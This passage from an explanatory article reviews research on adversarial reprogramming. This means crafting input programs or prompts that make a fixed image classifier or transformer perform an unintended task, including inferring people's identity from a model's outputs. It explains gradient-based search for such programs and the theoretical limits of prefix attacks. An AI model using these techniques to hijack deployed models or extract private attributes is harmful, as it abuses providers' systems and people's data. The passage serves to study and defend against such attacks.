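Real networks also replace negative values with zero, which distorts the distances. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) concluded that a random layer of this kind shrinks distances most between inputs that point in similar directions. Examples of the same class often do, so a random network would gather each class together without training. Ghorbel and colleagues cite this conclusion to explain their results.

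The conclusion is wrong because of a sign error, which Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, corrected. For inputs x and y at an angle θ, the squared distance after one wide random layer is approximately

½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖(sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

Giryes and his co-authors added the second term instead of subtracting it. With the correct sign, two inputs of equal length keep about 50% of their squared distance if they point in nearly the same direction, 34% if they are at right angles, and 25% if they point in opposite directions. A random layer therefore shrinks the distances between dissimilar inputs by a larger proportion, which is the opposite of what a classifier needs. Near neighbours mostly remain near neighbours, so matching can still work. But the layer's outputs only preserve a slightly distorted version of the relative distances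 between the raw inputs, and there is no reason to expect matching on them to work better than comparing the inputs directly.

### How much is the model's doing?

Ghorbel and colleagues ran their attack on an untrained network, a small image classifier with random weights. The table compares the attack's accuracy on this network with its accuracy on ResNet-18, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, using feature vectors in both cases. Because the two architectures differ, only the large gaps in accuracy are meaningful.

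| New task | Chance | Untrained network | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (CK+) | 1.2% | 67% | 65% |
| Emotion (CK+) | 17% | 48% | 56% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10% | 80% | 93% |
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 5% | 23% |

Training on ImageNet clearly helped with CIFAR-100, where objects of one kind can look very different from picture to picture, but it made no visible difference in identifying people. The untrained network did better at this than the emotion recogniser with the same architecture, which scored 33% or a little over 40%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. If the test conditions were the same, training on emotions made the network worse at telling people apart, as in the example with Ana.

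Some of the test pictures were also easy to match. One collection showed nine celebrities, and the researchers used an image generator to give each neutral portrait other expressions. Pictures made from the same portrait probably differ in little except the expression. Four models trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 matched them with 100% accuracy.

Ghorbel and colleagues don't report what an attacker would score by comparing the raw inputs, but other work gives a fair idea. For MNIST, *An Informal Introduction to Multiplet Neural Networks* (2020) describes a test that matched each new digit to the most similar of 60,000 stored digits, without any training, and got 97% right. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) cites an error rate of 2.3% for a version that also tries shifting the digit by one pixel. The best SnatchML result in the table is 93%. Ghorbel and colleagues call their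 MNIST accuracy comparable to the state of the art, but an attacker with that many stored digits would do better to compare the raw inputs without using the network.

The number of reference pictures per person strongly affects accuracy, and the SnatchML paper doesn't give it for each experiment. In *Face Recognition from a Single Image per Person*, Tan, Chen and colleagues measured this effect on the same 40 Olivetti faces using eigenfaces, an old technique that summarises each picture by a few common patterns of pixel variation and looks for the nearest match. It identified fewer than 65% of people with one reference picture each, and 95% with nine. Matching raw pixels, with five pictures of each person, gets about 96% right. SnatchML's results on these faces range from about 7% for one emotion recogniser to 94% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, so none beats what pixel matching can achieve.

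A trained network can help far more when there are very few references and the images are less uniform. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) includes a test with one reference for each of 20 classes. Matching raw pixels picked the right class 27% of the time, while matching the last-layer features of a trained classifier did so 70% of the time. The classifier had not been trained on those 20 classes, but it had been trained on others from the same collection, so the two tasks were much more closely related than heartbeats and speech are.

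### More classes than the model has labels

Unlike a lookup table of labels, matching outputs to stored references can give more distinct answers than the model has labels, because the answers come from the references. Two logits are enough to represent any number of people as points on a plane, although the points soon become hard to tell apart.

Ghorbel and colleagues measured this with networks trained on two to ten MNIST digit classes. They used each network to identify 4, 8, 20 or 40 people from the Olivetti face dataset, which gave 36 combinations of original and new class counts. Accuracy fell as the ratio of new classes to original ones rose, but one architecture still exceeded 80% at a ratio of five (20 people from four digits, or 40 from eight).

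The ratio mixes two effects. Forty faces are harder to tell apart than four for any method, and the accuracy of random guessing falls from 25% to 2.5%. A model with fewer labels also returns fewer logits, so the attacker has less to compare. In another experiment, they isolated the effect of output size by keeping only the highest 1, 10 or 100 of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 logits. Accuracy on faces, ethnicity and pneumonia rose with the number kept, but changed little beyond 100. A provider can therefore hinder this attacker somewhat by hiding all but the top few scores, though hiding only the lowest 900 has very little effect.

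### When the outputs are all an attacker has

Developers often store or share embeddings, which are feature vectors from a large general-purpose model, instead of the original pictures or documents. Someone who sees only the embeddings cannot compare the raw inputs, so anything an embedding reveals about a person is a leak, even if the original picture would have revealed it more easily and nothing special about the model preserved it.

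*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five models that turn brain scans into embeddings. A standard classifier, trained on the embeddings and tested on people it hadn't seen, identified a person's sex with 68% to 95% accuracy, depending on the model and the collection of scans. Guessing would give 50%, because the measure weights both sexes equally. The models that made it easiest to link two scans of the same person did not always reveal the most about sex, so a developer can't judge one risk by measuring the other.

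The attacker may not need access to the model that made the embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating text embeddings from one model's format into another's. The researchers could still infer attributes of the original text after translation, even for medical records, which were very different from the text the method had learned from. One condition they could identify was alveolar periostitis, a dental complaint that appears nowhere in the method's training data. They could also partly reconstruct the original texts.

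Chance is often the wrong baseline for measuring such leaks. An embedding that is useful for its task has to reveal the task's answer and whatever that answer implies. For example, an embedding that reveals gender also narrows down identity. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore counts as leakage only what an attacker learns about an attribute beyond what the task label already reveals. It also warns that one published method for removing protected features from embeddings of chest X-rays can increase this leakage when the attribute and the task label are strongly associated. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which looks for patients' recorded race in a language model's internal representations of clinical text, warns that a stronger attacker may still find an attribute when the small classifiers researchers use to test for leaks do not.

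## What could a fixed network be made to compute in principle?

The 2018 experiments did not determine whether a better input program for CIFAR-10 photographs existed. A mathematical proof can settle such questions by constructing a program or by showing that none exists.

### Switching off unhelpful neurons

Englert and Lazic proved that programs exist for a very simple kind of nonlinear network. It has d input values and one layer of k neurons, where k is the network's width. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, a step known as ReLU. The network's score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs,

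N(x) = a₁·max(w₁·x, 0) + … + aₖ·max(wₖ·x, 0),

and the sign of the score is its answer. All the weights are random, and each output weight a is as likely to be positive as negative.

The new task is to tell two noisy patterns apart. One pattern is a list of d pixels, each bright or dark, and the other is its negative. Every example starts as one of the two, and each pixel then keeps its value with probability ½ + τ and flips otherwise. At τ = ½ there is no noise, and near τ = 0 the picture is almost all noise. Each pixel equals ρ/√d or −ρ/√d, so the radius ρ sets the contrast. Englert and Lazic call this a Bernoulli task and model it on MNIST digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white. The attacker adds the program to the picture's own pixels instead of placing it around the picture as a frame.

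A small example has a network with three neurons and pictures with three pixels, each 1 (bright) or −1 (dark). The two patterns are all bright and all dark, and a positive score means "bright".

| Neuron | Weights on the pixels | Output weight | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 1 | +1 | Raises it for bright pictures (helpful) |
| B | −1, −2, −2 | −1 | Lowers it for dark pictures (helpful) |
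| C | 4, 2, 4 | −1 | Lowers it for bright pictures (unhelpful) |

Neuron C outweighs A, so the network gets most of the bright pictures wrong. The attacker wants a program that adds 0 to the sums in A and B and −10 to the sum in C. No picture can add more than 10 to C's sum, so C will then always output zero. These requirements give three equations in three unknowns, and the solution is (−2, 3, −2).

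| Mostly bright picture | Score without the program | Score with the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −5 | 5 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, −1, 1 | −5 | 1 |
| −1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |

The four mostly dark pictures get negative scores either way, so the program makes the network right on all eight.

The general proof also gives every unhelpful neuron a negative bias and leaves the helpful ones unchanged. This requires the width k to be at most the input dimension d, because each neuron adds an equation and the program has only one adjustable number per input value. With random weights and k ≤ d, the equations almost surely have a solution. Adding a fourth neuron to the example would usually make the equations impossible to satisfy exactly. An approximate solution might still work, so the attack may succeed even when the proof doesn't apply.

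The main result, Corollary 1, describes what happens as the input dimension d grows. Suppose that the width grows like d^κ, with κ at most 1, the radius no faster than d^r, and the difficulty 1/τ no faster than d^t. (The difficulty must also grow without limit, however slowly.) If

r < 1 − κ/2 and t < κ/2,

then the expected accuracy comes as close to 100% as anyone likes once d is large enough. Put another way, the radius must stay well below d/√k and τ well above 1/√k. For 10,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors, this gives the following rough limits.

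| Width | Radius well below | Share of correct pixels well above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 51% |

Wider networks tolerate more noise because they average over more neurons. At a width of 10,000, the noise limit is close to the best any classifier could achieve, since noisier pictures would contain too little information. But wider networks tolerate less contrast, because Englert and Lazic fix the total size of the biases. Each unhelpful neuron in a wider network therefore gets a smaller bias, which a high-contrast picture can overcome. A program with larger values would hold those neurons at zero more firmly, although the limited brightness range of real images restricts how large the values can be.

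Someone who knows the weights and the two patterns can find this program by solving the equations directly. Englert and Lazic did not prove that following the gradient would also find one, though it did in their experiments on larger untrained networks.

### When no program works

They also proved nearly the opposite for some trained networks. The design is the same, with no limit on width, but the training examples are now "orthogonally separable". Any two examples of the same class point less than 90° apart, and examples of different classes point at least 90° apart. Training continues forever in infinitely small steps. Given suitable starting weights, every neuron that still matters ends up pointing in one of two directions, v₊ for the positive class or v₋ for the negative class. However wide the network is, it then gives the same answers as a network with two neurons and the score

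max(v₊·x, 0) − max(v₋·x, 0).

Suppose v₊ is (1, 0) and v₋ is (0, 1), so that the score is max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0). In the new task, the positive picture is (−1, 1) and the negative picture is (1, −1). The attacker adds a program (p₁, p₂). The positive picture gets a positive score only if p₁ − 1 is greater than p₂ + 1, so p₁ must exceed p₂ by more than 2. The negative picture gets a negative score only if p₂ exceeds p₁ by more than 2, so no program can give both pictures the correct score.

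The attacker could escape by swapping the labels. With no program at all, the positive picture scores −1 and the negative picture scores 1, so reading every answer backwards gives perfect accuracy. The general theorem, Proposition 4, therefore covers only an output mapping that the attacker fixed in advance, and only tasks that point the wrong way for that mapping. For those tasks, no program can achieve an accuracy above

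½ + ½·exp(−2dτ²c²),

where c is the cosine of the angle between v₊ − v₋ and the new task's positive pattern. With 10,000 inputs and 55% of pixels correct, c = −0.5 gives a limit of 50.0002%, which is guessing. At c = −0.1 the limit is 80%. If the new task's pattern is random, c is typically only about 0.01 in size, and the limit of over 99% rules out almost nothing.

A random task would probably fail anyway, because the network now responds to only two weighted sums of the pixels. In the same example, each sum typically differs between the two classes by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither a program nor an output mapping can recover information that the sums leave out.

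A huge trained network can thus be less useful to an attacker than a much smaller random one, so parameter count alone doesn't determine what a program can achieve. But developers stop training after a finite time, and their data are rarely so neatly separated. Englert and Lazic didn't test whether long training makes reprogramming fail in practice, leaving that to future experiments.

### What a prompt can change

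Most language models are transformers, which these theorems don't cover. A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each token's list using a weighted average of information from the tokens around it. A *hard prompt* is ordinary text placed before the user's input. A *soft prompt* is a series of such lists that needn't correspond to any word. A *prefix* supplies lists like these to every layer, which gives the most control of the three.

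Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix can do to an attention layer in any transformer. Suppose that a token gives 60% of its attention to "salad", 30% to "tomato" and 10% to "fork". If a prefix takes half the attention, the three words get 30%, 15% and 5%. Their proportions are the same as before, and no prefix can change them within that layer. For a prefix of one token, the layer's output becomes

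α·b + (1 − α)·(old output),

where α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix and b is a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the user's text. A longer prefix can mix several such lists. Retraining the weights is more powerful because it can change which words get the most attention.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers they had trained. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Retraining its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but using a one-token prefix instead gave 0% accuracy. Another had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. A one-token prefix could make it perform any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

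Given a 12-token prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks could combine them, sorting digits and then adding one to each with 93% accuracy. It scored only 1% on counting how often each digit appeared, which none of its training tasks required. A small change to the weights of a four-layer model let it do the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values scored 0%. Prefixes seem to select and combine skills that a model already has, at least in models this small.

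*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from probability theory. It treats a trained model as a predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which task it faces. On this account, some tasks require changing the weights because no prompt can make the model perform them.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that longer prefixes move attention further from its original pattern, and on that basis disputes that fixed attention explains why prefixes often perform poorly. The finding is compatible with the proof, because a longer prefix can take a larger share of the attention, and the changed output of one layer can alter the proportions in the next.

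### Transformers that can compute anything

Other theorems seem to give an attacker far more power. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for any desired accuracy and any limit on how sharply a function may vary, one transformer can approximate every such function when given the right soft prompt. Such a transformer is called universal. Petrov and colleagues later proved that a transformer with prefixes can be universal too, with only one attention head, the unit that computes a set of attention weights. Its depth grows in proportion to the length of the input, according to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025). *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that one transformer of fixed size can compute anything a computer program can, given the right prompt.

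In each of these proofs, the researchers choose the weights so that prompting will work. Petrov and colleagues' earlier paper contains a simple example. If a model takes one word and returns one word, and the vocabulary has three words, there are 27 possible rules for turning inputs into answers. A one-word hard prompt can select at most three of these rules, but the researchers built a transformer in which one soft token can select any of the 27. The token is a list of the three answers, from which the network looks up the right one, so an attacker who could write the token would already have solved the task.

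The prompts can also be impractically long. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated that a universal construction by Hu and colleagues would need a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) numbers to memorise two input-output pairs, each two tokens long. The universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The eight-layer construction in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) needs far fewer tokens, but only with a standard nonlinear step replaced by one designed for the purpose. No fixed prompt length is enough for Turing completeness, because there are infinitely many computable functions and a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of any given length.

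Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function that varies gradually enough, given the right soft prompt. The user's input is one token, and the output is one number. Each token of the prompt stores a known input and its answer. Attention averages these answers, counting an answer more heavily when its stored input is closer to the user's. For example, an input midway between two stored inputs with answers 2 and 4 gets about 3.

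The attacker finds the prompt by solving linear equations, as in Englert and Lazic's proof. If the input has n values, each prompt token must satisfy n + 2 equations. A solution exists if the equations are independent and the network represents each token with at least n + 2 numbers. Random weights make the equations independent with probability 1, and trained weights would also work if they make the equations independent.

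The prompt length needed depends on how many independent ways the input can vary. For functions with limited steepness, and ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many prompt tokens for one-dimensional inputs and 64 times as many for ten-dimensional ones. When only the attention weights are random, the numbers in the prompt can be smaller if the network is wider, down to a minimum size.

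A random network can therefore be universal without having learned anything. The prompt supplies the new task one example at a time, much as SnatchML relies on stored references, and the network returns an average that the attacker could have computed without it.

### Limits that apply to ordinary weights

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* also shows that there are some pairs of examples that no soft prompt of any length can make a one-layer transformer with fixed weights reproduce. Meyer and colleagues extended this result to layers with several attention heads, under much weaker assumptions. Hsu and Lai's result doesn't contradict it, because their input is a single token and their output is a single number. In the impossible cases, two longer inputs share a token, and the network has to produce a specific list of numbers for that token in each. Both negative results concern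 a single layer, whereas commercial language models have dozens.

Meyer and colleagues also proved that, for transformers of any depth, the number of arbitrary input-output pairs a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length. With hard prompts, this follows from counting. A vocabulary of V words gives Vⁿ prompts of n words, but there are Vᵏ ways to assign one-word answers to k questions. When k is greater than n, there are too few prompts to produce every set of answers. Soft prompts can take infinitely many values, but a transformer gives almost the same output for almost identical prompts, so only a finite number make a useful difference and a similar counting argument applies.

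They also proved that no prompt, however long, can exceed a certain ceiling, but the ceiling is far too high to matter. For a model the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model that represents each token with 768 numbers, the leading term in their formula exceeds 10^1,300 pairs, even if the model is very insensitive to its input.

These limits apply to arbitrary answers, which a prompt has to store individually. A rule such as "sort these numbers" covers unlimited cases, and a model that can already sort needs only a few words to apply it. An attacker who wants to use an existing skill may never come near the storage limit.

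Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, found that if a hard prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the question has so little influence that questions of the same length and with the same last token get nearly the same answer. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its average effect per answer token shrinks. A short prompt could still determine which long answer appears, though, because a large effect on the first few words barely changes the average. For some transformers, prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answer avoid both problems. The thresholds depend on the transformer, so a provider can't tell from the theorems at what prompt length its own model would have these problems.

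### Finding a prompt that exists

Yu and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a suitable hard prompt exists is NP-complete if the prompt's length may grow only moderately with the length of the answers. Anyone can quickly check a proposed prompt, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle with yes-or-no unknowns, similar to the one the Notre Dame group tested on web servers, into a transformer and a question, so that a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With 50 unknowns, there are about 10^15 combinations.

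This result concerns the hardest cases, and the researchers built the transformer to produce one. But an attacker only needs an adequate program for one particular model. Elsayed and colleagues found theirs by following the gradient, and Neekhara and colleagues found some by trial and error, using only the model's top label for each input. The theorem also doesn't apply to soft prompts, which Hsu and Lai can calculate directly for their network.

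An attacker also needs enough examples to be sure that a prompt works on new cases. By Yu and colleagues' formula, a ten-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 94,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on new cases is within ten percentage points of its rate on the examples. This guarantee covers every transformer and every task, so a particular attack can need far fewer examples. Tsai and colleagues used only about 900 examples to find input programs containing hundreds of thousands of numbers.

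### Consequences for a deployed model

Most of the positive theorems don't apply to deployed models, which usually have many layers and weights that came from ordinary training. A proof that a transformer with specially chosen weights is universal doesn't show that a commercial one is. The constructions also require the attacker to know the exact weights and to be able to supply any numbers as input. A provider that accepts only text prevents the use of soft prompts, and one that accepts only ordinary image files limits how large a program's values can be. These restrictions make the attacker's job harder, but they don't guarantee that no program exists.

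A provider can't use the negative theorems to certify a model as safe either. They rule out particular tasks for one-layer or collapsed networks, or arbitrary sets of answers too large for the prompt. A spammer who wants an image classifier to read captchas doesn't need any of these. If the classifier already detects the right shapes, the program only has to use what it detects.

The skills a model has may therefore matter most, and identifying them requires testing. Petrov and colleagues suggest testing with prefixes. They reason that if no prefix can make a model perform a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. But failing to find a prefix that works doesn't prove that none exists.

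## Why does reprogramming succeed on some networks and fail on others?

The theorems don't cover most real networks, so the evidence about those comes from experiments. The first results were puzzling. Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram six untrained image classifiers to read handwritten digits. Networks with the same architectures had got about 95% or more of the digits right when they were trained on ImageNet before being reprogrammed. Five of the untrained networks got between 10% and 45% right, where guessing gets about 10%. The sixth, ResNet-50, got 93%, almost as many as its trained counterpart. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, deeper networks of the same family, got only 18% and 10%.

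The search for ResNet-50's program may have benefited from using 200 digits in each step, against 80 for the two deeper networks. But the searches on Inception V3 and Inception V4 processed 20 million digits, against 12 million for ResNet-50, and reached only 45% and 19% accuracy. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that networks with random weights might have performed badly simply because the weights were poorly scaled, but they didn't test this.

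### When digits need conflicting changes

In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried to reprogram CWNet, a small network that recognised handwritten Chinese digits, to read Arabic digits. They expected this to be easy, but it failed however they tuned the search, so they looked for a general explanation.

They began with the gradient of the error on a single digit, which has one entry for each pixel of the program. Averaging these gradients over all the digits gives the average gradient, g. If the error changed in a straight line as the program changed, then adding a program δ would give

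error with δ ≈ error with a blank frame + δ·g.

Each pixel of the program can take any value between −1 and 1. To lower the error as much as possible, the attacker sets a pixel to −1 where g is positive and to 1 where g is negative. The best program is therefore −sign(g), and it lowers the error by

‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + … ,

the sum of the sizes of all the entries in g. For example, if g is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), the best program is (−1, 1, −1) and the error falls by 0.6.

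This sum can be small even when every digit's own gradient is large, because the gradients may cancel when the attacker averages them. Zheng and colleagues measure this with the gradient alignment, r, which is ‖g‖₁ divided by the average of the same sum for the individual digits. It ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows the calculation for two digits and a program of three pixels.

| Gradient for first digit | Gradient for second digit | Average, g | ‖g‖₁ | Average of the two digits' sums | r |
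|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the first row, any change that helps one digit harms the other equally, so no single program helps. A linear model with two labels behaves like this when it is equally unsure about two pictures that need different labels. In the second row, the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles). Each digit depends on a different pixel, so the program (−1, 0, −1) fully helps both.

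To get r = 1, the gradients must never have opposite signs at the same pixel. Orthogonal gradients can fail this condition. Those in the third row have opposite signs at the second pixel, and r is only 0.5. This contradicts Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that orthogonal gradients always give r = 1. They infer from it that images with many pixels should be favourable, since unrelated gradients are nearly orthogonal when there are many pixels. But unrelated gradients often have opposite signs at the same pixel. For n of them with normally distributed entries, r is about 1/√n however many pixels there are, or about 0.03 for 1,000 digits.

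A larger program can still help, because ‖g‖₁ then sums more terms. Zheng and colleagues tested this by shrinking the square that contained the digit and its frame from 224 pixels wide to 64, which left about one-fifteenth as many pixels for the program. With two image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, accuracy on Arabic digits fell from 90.1% to 76.5% for the older AlexNet and from 90.6% to 70.6% for the newer EfficientNet.

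The straight-line approximation is only reliable for small changes, but a program can use the full range of brightness. In the experiments, Zheng and colleagues therefore took small steps instead of applying −sign(g) all at once. They moved each pixel by 0.005 in that direction, recalculated the gradient, and repeated this 10,000 times.

### One architecture, four histories

Zheng and colleagues tried 14 combinations of network, original training and new task. The AlexNet results are the most informative because the architecture stays the same while the training varies. The new tasks were Arabic digits from MNIST, Chinese digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs, each with ten classes.

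| AlexNet's original training | New task | Accuracy | r before the search | r after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Chinese digits | 97.2% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet photographs | Arabic digits | 90.1% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.0% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 49.1% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 21.8% | 0.92 | 0.05 |
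| None | Chinese digits | 28.7% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| None | Arabic digits | 20.5% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

EfficientNet showed the same pattern, reaching 98.1% on Chinese digits and 90.6% on Arabic ones after training on ImageNet. Without training, it scored 9.0% and 11.8%, the same as with a blank frame, so the search had not improved its accuracy. CWNet got 45.3% of Chinese digits right after training on Arabic ones, and 19.1% of Arabic digits right after training on Chinese ones.

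Similarity between the original and new tasks didn't help. A network trained on photographs of fish and birds was much easier to reprogram to read digits than one trained to read other digits. A network's accuracy before the search didn't matter either. With a blank frame, even the networks that later did best classified no more than about 14% of digits correctly, because they put nearly every digit into the same few classes.

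Zheng and colleagues conclude that reprogramming works best when the network has learned a complex function and the new task is simple. They argue that a large network trained on a small, simple dataset still learns only a simple function. They cite earlier findings that the layers of such a network become similar and that some of them barely affect its output. This would explain why reprogramming AlexNet worked so much better after it was trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million varied photographs than after it was trained on 7,000 pictures of Chinese digits.

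Neither parameter count nor architecture can explain the differences in the AlexNet table, so the original training must matter, at least for this kind of search. The complexity of the learned function may be the reason, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure it. Another possible reason is that the researchers padded small images with blank pixels to fill the network's input, apparently during the original training as well. If so, the digit-trained networks had only ever seen blank borders, and the program had to work through a part of the image that had never mattered in training. Photographs fill the whole frame, so networks trained on them have learned to respond to the edges of the image. Training on digits enlarged to fill the frame would have separated the two explanations.

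### Why alignment doesn't forecast success

Englert and Lazic object that a provider cannot learn how vulnerable a model is by measuring gradient alignment beforehand. Across the 14 tasks, alignment before the search had no significant correlation with final accuracy. AlexNet's highest value, 0.92, came from one of its worst failures, probably because the network put almost all the digits into one class and most of them therefore needed the same change. Only alignment measured after the search tracked accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.98, and by then the attacker already knows whether the program works.

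Englert and Lazic call the second correlation unsurprising, and high alignment could be a result of success rather than its cause. Once a program works, most digits have very little error left and contribute almost nothing to the average gradient, so fewer gradients remain to cancel one another. If the gradients were unrelated, r would be about 0.03 with 1,000 digits contributing and about 0.22 with 20. The first-order model still explains how one program can fail to serve many inputs, but the correlation doesn't show that conflict between inputs caused the failures.

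### Getting random networks to work

Englert and Lazic then returned to the untrained networks, suspecting that something simple was wrong with them. They looked at batch normalisation layers, which were in all six architectures they tested. During training, such a layer records the mean and variance of the values that reach it. In use, it subtracts that mean and rescales by that variance, which keeps the values in a workable range as they pass through the network.

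An untrained network has no recorded mean or variance for its normalization layers to use. The software Englert and Lazic used fills in a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so these layers change nothing, and values can grow or shrink as they pass through the network. If each of 100 layers enlarged the values by 5%, they would end up about 130 times too large. If each shrank them by 5%, less than 1% of their size would remain. In either case, even if a suitable program exists, it may be very hard to find.

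Englert and Lazic fixed this by passing 50 images of random noise through each network, letting the normalisation layers record the means and variances, and then freezing everything. The weights stayed random, and the noise contained no information about digits or photographs. They then searched for programs in two ways. One placed the digit in a frame, as in 2018, and the other stretched the digit to full size and blended it faintly into the program.

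Elsayed and colleagues had tested four of the same architectures. The table compares their results for untrained networks with Englert and Lazic's, which are averages over five random networks. In both frame experiments, the digit took up about a tenth of the image's width, and in the blend it had a weight of 4.6%.

| Untrained network | 2018 result, frame | Normalisation set from noise, frame | Normalisation set from noise, blend |
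|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4% | 77.3% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-101 V2 | 17.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-152 V2 | 10.3% | 33.6% | 72.0% |

Three of the four networks did much better than in 2018. ResNet-50 V2 did worse, so the searches must have differed in other ways that mattered. Across all six architectures, the blended programs reached 72.0% to 91.8%. EfficientNet-B0 was the easiest to reprogram overall, and ResNet-152 V2 was the hardest. Englert and Lazic leave the reason for these differences to future work. Depth alone doesn't explain them, since the 101-layer network did slightly better than the 50-layer one.

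The best result, 91.8% for EfficientNet-B0, comes from the blended scheme, so it does not directly contradict Zheng and colleagues' 11.8%. But with a frame and digits of about the same size as Zheng and colleagues used, Englert and Lazic still got between 88% and 89%, a gap of 77 percentage points between two untrained networks of the same family.

If Zheng and colleagues left the normalisation at its default settings, that probably caused much of the gap. But the searches also differed. Englert and Lazic used all 60,000 training digits and took about 24,000 steps with Adam, which adapts the step size for each pixel, while Zheng and colleagues used 5,000 digits and 10,000 steps of fixed size. A clean test would change only the normalisation.

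Chance also affects whether reprogramming succeeds. When Englert and Lazic enlarged the framed digit to about a third of the image's width, EfficientNet-B0 averaged 66.4% with a standard deviation of 37 points. They attribute such large spreads to some trials failing completely while others succeeded. The trials used the same architecture, parameter count and search method, and differed only in their random numbers. A researcher who ran only one trial could have concluded either that the network was easy to reprogram or that it was immune.

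Apparent resistance may thus be a failure of the search. If a provider fails to reprogram its own model, an attacker may still do better with a stronger optimiser, a different way of combining program and input, or more attempts. Some networks do resist reprogramming, as Englert and Lazic's own theorem about networks trained indefinitely shows. But accuracy alone can't distinguish real resistance from a failed search, and it isn't known which explains the failure on Zheng and colleagues' digit-trained AlexNet.

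It is also hard to argue that reprogramming needs a complex learned function, since it worked on random networks, which have learned nothing. Harder tasks may need one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, the same blended scheme reached only about 70% to 78% accuracy. Even the digit results have little value to an attacker, because comparing raw pixels with stored digits works better.

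### Random language models

Untrained transformers show more clearly which tasks need training. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the inner layers of small language models at their random starting values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final list into a prediction. This gives far more control than a single input program because it changes how every token is represented and how the output is read.

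They tested two-layer networks with a width, or list length, of either 1,024 or 16 numbers. The last column gives results for narrow networks that they trained in full.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the text | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
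| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether brackets are balanced | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Some results suggest that the trained parts were not solving the tasks by themselves. The bracket task has only four tokens, so there was little to train besides the codes for position. On the remainder task, training the output layer alone gave 0.4% accuracy on new examples, so reading a random network's values differently was not enough, and the inputs also had to be in a suitable form.

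Zhong and Andreas attribute the successes to what they call subspace selection. The learned embeddings confine the network's inner values to a few directions in which the random layers already compute something useful. A wider network has more directions available. To test this, they trained the embeddings of random networks to imitate smaller random transformers. The error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network increased from 12 to 16 to 32, even when the imitating network was 512 wide.

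Random networks did badly on tasks that need a lot of stored information. When Zhong and Andreas had networks of width 128 memorise arbitrary answers to pairs of numbers, a fully trained network learned 80.5% of the answers and a random one 4.5%. The random network had fewer adjustable values and also stored only about a seventh as much in each. On simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32, and extra layers didn't help. The random network's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

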